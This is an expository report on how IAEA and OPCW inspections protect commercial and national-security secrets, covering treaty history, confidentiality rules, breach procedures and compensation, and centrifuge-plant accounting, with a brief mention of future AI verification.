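# Protecting trade secrets during nuclear, chemical and AI inspections

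## What the inspections check and which secrets they expose

International inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants to check that states are keeping their treaty promises not to make weapons there. Two organisations do most of this work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has inspected sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) since 1997. Many of the sites are ordinary businesses, such as power stations, fuel factories and makers of plastics or ink. An inspector who can see enough to rule out a weapons programme can often see things that a competitor would pay for. Over several decades, governments, companies and the inspectorates have developed rules, access arrangements and instruments to limit that exposure.

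An international agreement to limit advanced AI would raise the same difficulty. Inspectors would need some way to check how companies train and run their models, but the computers they would have to examine also hold the companies' most valuable property: the model weights and the unpublished methods that produced them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

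### What the inspectors verify

The IAEA's main task comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty allows five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, to keep their weapons. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (IAEA glossary, 2022). Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection measures the agency uses to detect diversion of that material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them.

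Safeguards resemble a financial audit in which the auditor may also count the cash. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, set out the steps. A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that will hold it. Inspectors check that the plant matches the description, and the agency uses the design to work out how someone might remove material and where to watch for it. Each plant forms one or more accounting zones. For each zone the operator records what came in, what went out and what remains, and inspectors test the records by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. After each stocktaking the agency calculates a balance:

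*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The answer is rarely zero, even at a plant that has diverted nothing, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain. They aim to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the plutonium has already been separated from spent fuel, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

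Routine inspections go only to points that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. Ad hoc inspections check a state's first declaration and its imports and exports. After consulting the state, the IAEA can also carry out special inspections at undeclared places. The IAEA reports the results to its Board of Governors every year, and the Board can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council. This system concentrated on declared plants until 1991, when the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq showed how much it could miss. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

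The OPCW's work follows the same sequence of declaration, inspection and report, but the materials are harder to track. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which ended in July 2023 when the United States, the last holder, finished destroying its own. They also inspect the chemical industry, where many weapons ingredients have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. The CWC lists such chemicals in three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for legitimate purposes. Each year governments declare the plants that handle them above certain amounts, along with many plants that make other organic chemicals.

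OPCW inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and may take samples. They look above all for undeclared chemicals from the first schedule, which covers warfare agents and their closest ingredients. They discuss preliminary findings with their hosts before leaving, then write a report, and the OPCW's Executive Council can consider any remaining doubts. A state that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory at short notice. Chemical inspectors often have to judge what a set of reactors and pipes could make, so they come closer to learning how the plant makes its products than nuclear inspectors, who can settle many questions by weighing and measuring material.

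### Three kinds of secret at one site

A uranium enrichment plant, for example, contains different kinds of secrets. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few percent, and bombs need far more. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium as a gas at very high speed, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. A plant links many centrifuges to repeat the process.

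The plant's prices and customer contracts are commercial secrets. A rival could use them to underbid the company, but nobody could build a weapon with them. The engineering knowledge needed to make centrifuges work and connect them in large numbers would help another state produce uranium for bombs. The plant's guard arrangements are a national security secret because they could help saboteurs or a foreign air force attack it.

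These secrets need different treatment because different people have a stake in them. A company can decide to disclose its own prices, and financial compensation can repair some of the damage if they leak. A company cannot safely waive secrecy over weapons knowledge, because the harm would fall on other countries. The inspectorate also has reason to limit how much weapons knowledge its staff acquire, since they come from many states. National security secrets belong to the government, which may refuse access regardless of what the company wants.

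A centrifuge design can belong to all three categories. It determines how cheaply the company can enrich uranium, it would help another state build a bomb sooner, and a government may classify it for its own security. These interests already overlapped in May 1968, when Rolf Ramisch, a West German disarmament official, spoke to Australian diplomats in New York, who reported the conversation to their Department of External Affairs (1968). He said West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges together and intended to judge any transfer of the technology by their own political views and economic interests. He also said the United States had pressed Japan to classify its centrifuge work, and that Japan had refused on the ground that its constitution gave it no power to do so.

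### The espionage objection

Diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, as nuclear power was becoming an international business. Under the drafts, inspectors would enter West German, Japanese and Italian plants, while American and British competitors stayed exempt. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann, an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, recalled several industrialised states complaining that inspection would impose costs on their industries alone. They also complained that it would increase the risk of industrial espionage, exposing proprietary technology and confidential dealings with customers and suppliers. Japan and West Germany pressed the espionage argument hardest, according to *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1980) by Goldschmidt, then chairman of the agency's Board of Governors.

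Part of the worry was about the inspectors' nationality. Members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) already had a shared inspectorate. According to an archive's introduction to *Non-Proliferation* (1968), a paper from the British cabinet's Defence and Oversea Policy Committee, British diplomats heard concerns in six European capitals in 1967 that if the IAEA absorbed Euratom's powers, inspectors from nuclear-weapon states could use their visits for commercial espionage.

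The objectors also wanted to restrict what inspectors could look at. In September 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a text that extended safeguards to nuclear facilities as well as the material inside them. West Germany, Italy and Japan all objected, according to a declassified U.S. State Department history of the talks. Japan's ambassador, Tanaka, accepted that inspectors might examine a facility where they could not otherwise verify the material, but he wanted the treaty to state only that safeguards would check the flow of material. The distinction mattered to manufacturers because walking through a building can reveal how its machines work, while measuring the uranium that enters and leaves reveals how much the plant processes.

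Italy feared a further distortion because France intended to stay outside the treaty. An Italian official argued that France might also escape Euratom's controls and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. His American counterpart doubted that investment would move for that reason.

### The offers of December 1967

President Lyndon Johnson responded for the United States on 2 December 1967, declaring that it was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards under the treaty began, he said, the IAEA could apply them to every American nuclear activity except those of direct national security significance. Two days later Frederick Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, made a similar offer in the House of Commons. Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, records that one member pointed out that Johnson had named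 about 80 civil reactors and asked Mulley to identify the British plants. Mulley replied that this would have to wait.

In the House of Lords debate that day (Hansard, 1967), Lord Carrington objected that the offer excluded the one activity anybody would want to exclude, and so achieved little in practice. Lord Shackleton, for the government, conceded that such inspections could not stop a nuclear power from making weapons. He suggested that the real burden was the risk of inspectors obtaining commercial information. On that view, the offer had a purpose even though the inspections would verify almost nothing about British weapons, because British companies would face the same risk that the treaty imposed on their foreign competitors.

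Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The Italian president also welcomed it. But on 6 December, according to the U.S. Department of State, West Germany was still asking its allies for assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal and would apply only to materials. When a German ambassador said in New York the following May that espionage was no longer an issue, Ramisch contradicted him, saying that German industry still considered espionage a major concern in making and processing nuclear fuel, where small adjustments to the fuel could have large economic effects over time. He added that some American fuel companies shared the concern.

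The offers took more than a decade to produce agreements in force, and the inspections that followed were few. Von Baeckmann lists where the IAEA inspected in 1986:

| State | Agreement in force | Sites inspected in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | August 1978 | a centrifuge enrichment plant, a spent-fuel pond, a plutonium store |
| United States | December 1980 | a fuel fabrication plant, two power reactors |
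| France | September 1981 | a spent-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | a power reactor, a research reactor |

These visits took about 900 person-days, against about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons, so the nuclear-weapon states received roughly 11 percent of the total. Early planners had suggested that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states should take between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards at all their civil plants would require, but the agency never reached that level. A nuclear-weapon state could withdraw material from inspection by giving notice. Carlson and colleagues note that the agency usually cut these inspections first when money ran short.

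The offers therefore fell well short of equalising the burdens. Goldschmidt thought their effect was mainly psychological and compared the states making them to a traveller who may choose which suitcases customs officers open. His comparison is fair about the amount of inspection but overlooks which plants the IAEA chose. The agency deliberately favoured plants of advanced design and plants that mattered in international competition. The American fuel factory and the British centrifuge plant were both in branches of the industry where companies had most to lose. However, most of the inspection effort in nuclear-weapon states went to meeting obligations under other agreements.

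Equal exposure would not have made a German company's secrets safer, so protection had to come from limits on the inspections themselves. An IAEA committee negotiated these limits in 1970 and 1971. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that the resulting provisions had dispelled his country's fears "to a large extent". They confined routine visits to agreed points, capped the inspection effort, let states reject individual inspectors and required the agency to keep business information confidential. He wrote that the remaining fears would go once the nuclear-weapon states also had adequate safeguards and everyone had some practical experience. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, wanted inspectors to treat each part of the fuel cycle as a closed block and check what crossed its boundary, leaving the proprietary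 work inside undisturbed. He also insisted on complete equality of treatment. The offers helped bring states such as West Germany into the treaty, as von Baeckmann argues from the country's own declaration on signing, but they did less to settle what an inspector should be able to see.

### Enough evidence and nothing more

An inspector needs enough evidence to detect cheating. The inspected party, whether a state, a plant operator or a company, wants to reveal nothing else. Ramisch raised both concerns in his May 1968 conversation. He defended German industry's fears, but also argued that safeguards would prove too weak. The agency's measurements were uncertain by 1 to 2 percent, and that share of the plutonium expected worldwide in 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons. The Australians noted that most of it would be unsuitable for weapons. But at a plant handling 800 kilograms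 of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is still 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity.

Better accounting does not always close that gap. Carlson and colleagues report that at very large reprocessing plants, where operators extract plutonium from spent fuel, material accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Inspectors there need other evidence, and watching the process more closely also teaches them more about it. Ramisch called early for urgent work on "black box" inspection methods, in which instruments could do some of the checking instead of a person.

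Operators can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to hide violations. If an operator keeps inspectors out of a room, saying it needs to protect a centrifuge design, the inspectors cannot tell from outside whether it is actually hiding undeclared uranium. Accepting every such claim would help cheats avoid detection, but rejecting them all would expose honest companies' secrets and give governments good reason to resist inspection.

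The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons partly addresses this problem through the burden of proof. Inspectors look for diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the Board of Governors can act if the agency finds that it cannot verify that no material was diverted. The agency therefore does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which Carlson and colleagues think would usually be impracticable. An operator may also have a sound commercial reason to keep the door closed, but if inspectors have no other way to account for the material behind it, the state cannot expect the agency to confirm that nothing was diverted.

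## What the inspectorates may collect, keep and disclose

If the operator grants access, written rules govern what the inspectors may take away and who else may see it. A process flow diagram is a good test of those rules. This engineering drawing shows how material moves through a plant's vessels and pipes, and it can include the temperature and pressure at each step. A nuclear inspector might need one to find where uranium could leave a production line, and a chemical inspector might need one to judge what a set of reactors could make. A competitor could use the same drawing to copy the plant.

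The basic rules for nuclear plants are in the 1972 model agreement, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The basic rules for chemical plants are in the CWC's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The OPCW (2017) fills in the detail in a 67-page policy, which its member states first adopted in 1997 and have revised since.

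### What inspectors may ask for

Paragraph 8 of the model agreement limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities, and the annex sets a similar limit for the OPCW. The annex also requires the OPCW to specify as precisely as possible what information a state must provide.

Even the minimum information that inspectors need can be extensive. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that inspectors checking a plant's design go further into the plant than on routine visits. They may enter control rooms, storage rooms and places that hold no nuclear material, often while the plant is stopped for a stocktaking. An operator could hardly keep the plant's flow diagram entirely hidden from inspectors during such a check.

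The model agreement gives the operator some protection by allowing the IAEA, at the state's request, to draw a special accounting zone around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then concentrate on what crosses the zone's boundary, much as Imai had proposed. This depends on accurate measurements at the boundary and some way of accounting for what stays inside.

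For chemical plants, the OPCW and the state do most of their bargaining in facility agreements, which cover individual sites. These set out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, and where confidential papers will stay. The policy also separates information by its relevance to the convention. A state must disclose what is needed to show compliance. It may also disclose unrelated secrets if that helps its case, and the inspectors must then protect them. It may refuse access to other unrelated secrets, within its treaty rights, but it may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

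### Who may see it

A company that must show its diagram to an inspector will want to know who the inspector is. Paragraph 85 of the model agreement requires the IAEA's Director General to send the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to reply. Under paragraph 9, it can object then or at any later time without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose somebody else. These rules eased much of the worry in 1967 about inspectors' nationality.

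A state's right to refuse inspectors has a limit, because a state that refused everybody would have no inspections. If repeated refusals impede the agency's work, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol also reverses the effect of silence, so a state that does not reject an inspector within three months of receiving the notice has accepted that inspector. The IAEA prefers this approach because slow replies and refusals disrupt its planning.

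The CWC likewise lets a state refuse an inspector in writing. It goes further than the model agreement by also requiring notice about staff who never visit the plant. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears any employee to see confidential information about activities there. This would include an analyst in The Hague who wanted to study the diagram, but the annex mentions no right to refuse office staff.

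The state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer. If the host agrees to admit the observer, a representative of the accusing government may see confidential information. The policy makes that government responsible for the observer's conduct and requires it to have legal penalties available for a breach of confidence, comparable to those its own officials would face.

### Leaving the diagram at the plant

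The simplest way to stop an inspectorate from leaking a document is to keep it out of the inspectorate's files. Paragraph 8 lets a state ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state need not send the agency a copy, as long as the original remains available for inspectors to consult again. The CWC similarly allows photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one site to be kept there under lock and key. According to the OPCW policy, this should be possible for highly sensitive information, such as process flow diagrams, in most inspections. During the visit, inspectors treat such a diagram as they would the OPCW's most sensitive papers.

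If the diagram stays with the inspected party, nobody can steal it from an office in Vienna or The Hague. But that party then holds the evidence behind the inspectors' conclusion, and the next team has to trust that the drawing has not been changed. The IAEA partly guards against this by periodically comparing the declared design with the plant. An altered drawing would help a cheat only if inspectors failed to notice that the pipes didn't match it.

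Inspectors may also collect information unintentionally. The OPCW policy counts chemicals carried by dust, filters and clothing as information, because laboratory analysis of the residue could reveal details of a process. Inspectors must not record unrelated secrets or pass them on, even to others on the team. They must return any such material or destroy it under the host's supervision. To prevent accidental collection, a team may clean its equipment, change clothes or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If an instrument has picked up something sensitive, the team can send it to the OPCW under joint seal for decontamination, which a representative of the host may watch. As a last resort, the team leaves the instrument at the plant.

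The OPCW also gives the host copies of the material its inspectors have gathered. Inspectors must treat anything missing from those copies as irrelevant to the inspection. Information that the host considers confidential may leave the site only if the host consents or has received a copy. This is a useful check for the host government, which cannot search inspectors' papers because they have legal immunity. Hosts can also cover equipment, as a later section describes.

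Inspectors can remember what they see, so the rules also bind them personally. Each OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. The convention's confidentiality annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. The difference could matter to a company whose process settings stay valuable for 20 years. In the sixth year after leaving, an inspector would still be bound by the convention, but the secrecy agreement would have expired. The OPCW's breach procedures call for a review of that agreement for possible use in legal action, so its expiry could weaken a case.

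### Labels, logs and locked rooms

If the diagram goes to The Hague, the state that provides it chooses one of three classification levels. That level determines how the OPCW must handle the diagram.

| Level | Harm that disclosure could cause | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudice to the convention, a state, a company or a person | Routine correspondence, general reports on results |
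| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production technology, general cost information |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to commercial secrecy or national security | Samples and their results, process flow diagrams, detailed customer lists |

A state can classify its annual declarations at any of the three confidentiality levels. If it submits papers that appear confidential but have no label, the OPCW's Director-General assigns a provisional classification and consults the state. During an inspection, inspectors must treat unlabelled confidential information as Highly Protected, the strictest level, until the host state decides otherwise. The OPCW cannot lower the classification of a state's information without that state's written consent, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit.

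When the OPCW itself has to judge how sensitive something is, it considers the damage disclosure would do to the owner and any selective advantage it would give to someone else, which expressly includes a commercial firm. The second test helps businesses because a company might struggle to put a figure on the harm from a leaked diagram, yet easily show that a competitor would benefit from it.

Whatever a document's label, a person may read it only if they need it for a particular task. This is the need-to-know principle, and seniority alone does not qualify anyone. For Highly Protected information, a senior official must define each person's access in writing, case by case. The OPCW logs who saw a confidential item, with the date and time. An employee who wants to copy a Highly Protected document normally needs another authorised official's consent, and each copy is numbered. As far as effective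 verification allows, the files use codes in place of plant names, so that a stray page would not immediately identify its owner. An internal oversight office audits the system separately from the staff who run it.

Strict handling of documents can weaken verification a little, even when everyone follows the rules, because it can delay their delivery to The Hague. In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, the OPCW (2008) told governments not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. An accredited representative had to make an appointment and deliver them in a designated room, where two staff members checked the representative's identity. The supplement also assured governments that staff strictly controlled unclassified papers. A government without a large mission in The Hague would first have to send its papers there by diplomatic pouch. The OPCW announced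 an electronic alternative, the Secure Information Exchange, in 2014. In a status report on the system, the OPCW (2026) still warned that using the pouch could delay declarations, which could affect their evaluation and the planning of inspections.

The IAEA's internal rules are much harder for outsiders to examine. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and lets employees see information about a state only if their duties require it. It does not describe files, labels or logs. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, goes further by requiring a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with general principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

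Those headings closely match three of the four parts of the CWC's annex, which negotiators had completed several years earlier. The annex's remaining part covers protection during the visit itself, which the Additional Protocol deals with in a separate article. But the annex sets out its requirements in the treaty, where any company can read them, while Article 15 leaves the requirements to the Board. The IAEA describes its system as comprehensive, with classification and access controls, and refers readers to a 2010 briefing on a website for member states. A plant manager can therefore look up exactly how the OPCW should copy a flow diagram, but with the IAEA has to rely on the Board's supervision and on whatever the national government passes on.

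### What goes into the report

An OPCW inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. It would normally leave out the flow diagram, although it might record that the equipment matched the declared process. If even that statement revealed too much, the staff would have to rewrite it in a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state.

If the host and inspectors disagree about whether a fact is relevant, the policy requires them to consult. If the inspection team still maintains that the fact bears on compliance, the host may not object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings. Without this rule, the host could have used its power to classify information to keep such facts out of the findings.

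The IAEA reports mainly in numbers. For each accounting zone, it tells the state how much material is unaccounted for over a period and how accurate that figure is. Standard arrangements call for a statement on each inspection within 60 days. For activities under the Additional Protocol, the agency must report what it did within 60 days and its overall conclusions every year. It sends all of this to the national authority, not directly to the plant operator, so a company learns the results of its own inspection only if its government shares them.

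The two organisations differ most in what they disclose to other member states. The annex obliges the OPCW to share each member state's initial and annual declarations with all the others, along with general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification. A high classification does not prevent this, because under the policy a member state's need to know that others are complying is unconditional. The home governments of a chemical company's competitors may therefore learn its declared activities, but they should not receive its flow diagrams.

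Those governments must treat the information according to its classification, and normally protect it at least as well as their own comparable secrets. If the OPCW asks, they must explain how they handle it and, under the policy, name the individuals who received it. Even so, a declaration could leak from more places as the membership grows.

The IAEA assumes the opposite. Paragraph 5 forbids it to pass information obtained through safeguards to any other state, organisation or person, except what its Board and staff need. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board and the states concerned agree. Under the agency's older system, last revised in 1968, the Board could publish summary lists of safeguarded items without asking the states. Standard arrangements now provide for publishing a state's approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of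 its plants, which may include names and locations.

### Can anyone check the inspectors?

One objection to this secrecy is that outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the inspectors asked hard questions or accepted easy answers. A finding of compliance would then depend on trust in the inspectorate, although inspection was meant to reduce how much states had to take on trust.

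The objection is largely right about what the public can see. The OPCW may publish general information about how it carries out the convention, but it needs a country's consent to release specific information about inspections there. IAEA results reach the public in broad terms. For example, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, a trade-press report on one year's results, covers which states changed their agreements and notes that the agency no longer draws conclusions for states that still use an old version of the protocol for countries with little nuclear material. This shows readers where the agency thinks its evidence falls short, but not how much uranium was unaccounted for at any one plant.

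Governments are better placed, especially under the CWC. They can compare a neighbour's declaration with their own export records and intelligence. If a declared plant seems too small for the chemicals it buys, they can ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection. But they cannot easily repeat the inspectors' reasoning. Under the OPCW's general rule, a government that wants confidential details for such a purpose needs the agreement of the state they concern. Under the IAEA system, governments that do not sit on the 35-member Board have even less information. The Board can see specific information, in addition to its annual report, when the agency's work requires it.

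Even with access to declarations, the inspected government is the only party outside the inspectorate that sees most of the evidence about a plant. It will complain if the inspectors were too intrusive, but it has no reason to point out that they were too lenient. Internal auditors can check that staff followed the rules, but it is harder to check whether an inspector correctly judged what a set of pipes could produce.

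Access widens when a problem becomes serious. The IAEA's Board can examine the specific evidence before it refers a case to the Security Council. The OPCW's Executive Council or its conference of all member states can take a case to the United Nations and decide to release confidential information for that purpose. The OPCW's policy requires the Director-General to obtain the accused state's written consent, but adds that a state must not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. The policy is less clear about what happens if the state refuses, and a government under serious suspicion could exploit that ambiguity to gain time.

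Publishing flow diagrams would do little to answer the objection, since few foreign ministries could interpret them. Other governments would gain more from a fuller account of why the inspectors reached their conclusion. The OPCW's rules leave some room for this, because staff can classify a document paragraph by paragraph, or put the secrets in a separate annex, so that the less sensitive parts can be shared more widely. The inspectorate and the inspected state choose whether to explain enough for another government to judge an inspection, and confidentiality gives both an acceptable reason to say little.

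### After a leak

If the diagram turned up in a competitor's office, the company would first have to go to its own government. The OPCW's Director-General must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach or there is other sufficient indication of one. The annex gives companies no right to demand an investigation, although a government can nominate industry representatives for the investigators to consult.

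The policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its intention or consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation, even if nothing leaks. This matters because careless handling, such as a missing entry in an access log, is easier to detect than a leak, and a company may never be able to prove that a competitor obtained its diagram.

The procedure then runs as follows:

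1. The Director-General reviews the allegation. If there is enough evidence for a case to answer, and it affects a state's interests, he or she informs the Executive Council.
2. Investigators examine records and interview staff. Meanwhile the OPCW can remove a suspect from certain duties, cut off access to files, withhold pay or impose a suspension.
3. The Director-General reports whether a breach took place and how serious it was. Those directly involved receive the full report, and other member states can ask for a version without the secrets. If the investigation takes more than three months, there should be an interim report.
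4. The OPCW disciplines any employee it finds responsible. It can censure former employees, bar them from future jobs or take away benefits such as money due from the staff savings fund.

These penalties may not deter somebody who has left for a well-paid job with a competitor. Criminal prosecution might, but OPCW staff have immunity from national courts for what they did at work. The Director-General can waive it only if an individual was responsible for a serious breach that caused damage. A national court must then have jurisdiction, and the authorities must be willing to prosecute. If the person has moved to a country outside the convention, the OPCW can do little more than ask that country to act.

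If the state disagrees with the Director-General's findings, it can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other OPCW office. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it can report on the facts and recommend a solution, but its report is not binding. It can give a binding ruling only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to accept one. The commission still meets annually, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) presented it as part of the system for handling breaches.

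Article 15 requires the IAEA to have procedures for handling breaches but does not set them out, and the agency's member states have no treaty text comparable to the OPCW's rules on investigations and waivers of immunity. They do have a firmer way to settle disputes, because the model agreement provides for binding arbitration. The state and the agency each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The clause covers disputes about interpreting or applying the agreement, which could include its promise to protect industrial secrets, although it was probably not written for individual thefts.

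### Who pays the company

Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. A company that lost a valuable process to a dishonest inspector could not expect the OPCW to pay for the loss. Member states had an interest in this rule because they fund the OPCW and would have had to cover its losses.

The IAEA's model agreement has no such exclusion. Paragraph 17 applies international law to claims between the state and the agency for damage resulting from safeguards, other than damage from a nuclear accident. The wording looks broad enough to cover a leaked trade secret, but the claim would belong to the state, which would have to take up the company's case and show that the agency had caused the loss.

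Compensation is therefore largely a question of national law. The OPCW policy expressly declines to prescribe how states should provide it. The United States did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which also tries to keep some information out of inspectors' hands altogether. Unless the convention requires it, an inspection of an American plant may not extend to:

- financial, pricing or personnel data
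- sales and marketing data, other than data on shipments
- research or patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules

The Act treats these categories as confidential business information, as well as chemical structures, plant designs and operating methods. A flow diagram would qualify, even though inspectors may need to see it. The protection also binds American officials, since they accompany inspectors and receive the company's declarations. They may pass the information to the OPCW and other member states as the convention requires, but a competitor cannot obtain it through an ordinary freedom-of-information request.

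If an inspector leaks the diagram anyway, the company can sue the American government. The Act treats the loss as a taking of private property for public use, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation. Once the company presents evidence that an inspector's acts or omissions led to the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its information, the government must disprove the claim. This helps the company considerably, because it will rarely be able to see the OPCW's logs or question its staff. Among other things, the court considers how valuable the information was and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

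The government can then try to recover its costs from those responsible, and the Act provides for sanctions against foreign companies and governments involved. In effect, American taxpayers insure the company against a dishonest inspector. That gives the government a financial reason to supervise visits closely and to object when inspectors ask for more than they need. The company must still prove the first part of its case, and a competitor who has learned one useful temperature from a diagram may leave very little evidence. A company in another country can bring a similar claim only if that country's law provides for one.

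## Inspecting uranium enrichment plants without revealing the centrifuges

Governments with uranium enrichment plants wanted to limit what inspectors saw of the centrifuges. For more than a decade, they and the inspectorates could not agree on whether inspectors should enter the centrifuge halls. In 1983 they agreed that inspectors would do most of their checking outside the halls and make short visits inside at times the operator could not predict.

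### What a cascade hall reveals

A gas centrifuge contains a hollow cylinder, the rotor, which spins upright inside an airless casing. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, explains how the machine enriches uranium. The plant feeds in uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The spinning pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, while a circulating current carries slightly enriched gas to one end of the rotor and depleted gas to the other, where fixed scoops draw it off. A magnetic bearing supports the rotor at the top and a needle bearing at the bottom.

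One centrifuge handles very little gas and enriches it only slightly. Operators run many centrifuges side by side, as a stage, to process more gas, and link stages in series, as a cascade, to enrich it further. Each stage passes its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas to the previous one. If the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium is 1.5 times as high in each stage's enriched stream as in its depleted stream, about ten stages will raise natural uranium to 3 percent uranium-235.

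The same centrifuges can make weapons material if the operator links enough of them in series. After such a rearrangement, the gas in a centrifuge cascade settles in less than an hour, according to Whitaker, compared with 10 to 40 days for gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method. Inspectors therefore need to see how the pipes connect the cascades, but they have much less need to see inside the centrifuges.

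*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) says that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of centrifuge rotors, bearings, scoops and housings, which both governments and operators consider highly sensitive. The casing normally hides these parts. The document also advises designers to consider covering instrument displays, which could reveal the centrifuges' operating conditions. But it recommends labelling or colour-coding the main pipes and laying them out so that an inspector can follow each one from end to end.

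In practice, the pipes and the centrifuges are close together on a crowded floor. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) examined a centrifuge plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. It found that frequent access to the cascade floor would give inspectors most of the information they needed, but could also expose more technology than access to any other part of the building. Even a side bay containing chemical traps could reveal important information.

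### Accounting for a closed box

If a state asks for a special accounting zone around the cascades, inspectors can treat everything inside as a closed box and check the uranium that crosses the boundary without entering the hall. The uranium travels in steel cylinders, which hold about 14 tonnes each for feed and waste and about 2.5 tonnes for product, according to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014).

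Two quantities must balance: the total uranium and the uranium-235. If *F*, *P* and *W* are the weights of feed, product and waste, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, then:

*F = P + W*

*F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)*

Solving for the product gives:

*P = F × (x(F) − x(W)) ÷ (x(P) − x(W))*

Suppose a plant feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, makes product at 4 percent and leaves 0.25 percent in the waste. The product should weigh 1,000 × (0.00711 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.04 − 0.0025), or about 123 kilograms.

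| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 | 0.711% | 7.11 |
| Product | 123 | 4% | 4.92 |
| Waste | 877 | 0.25% | 2.19 |

Inspectors can check whether uranium is missing without knowing how many centrifuges the plant has, how fast they spin or how the operator arranged them. If somebody removes 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, the uranium balance will be 10 kilograms short and the uranium-235 balance 0.4 kilograms short.

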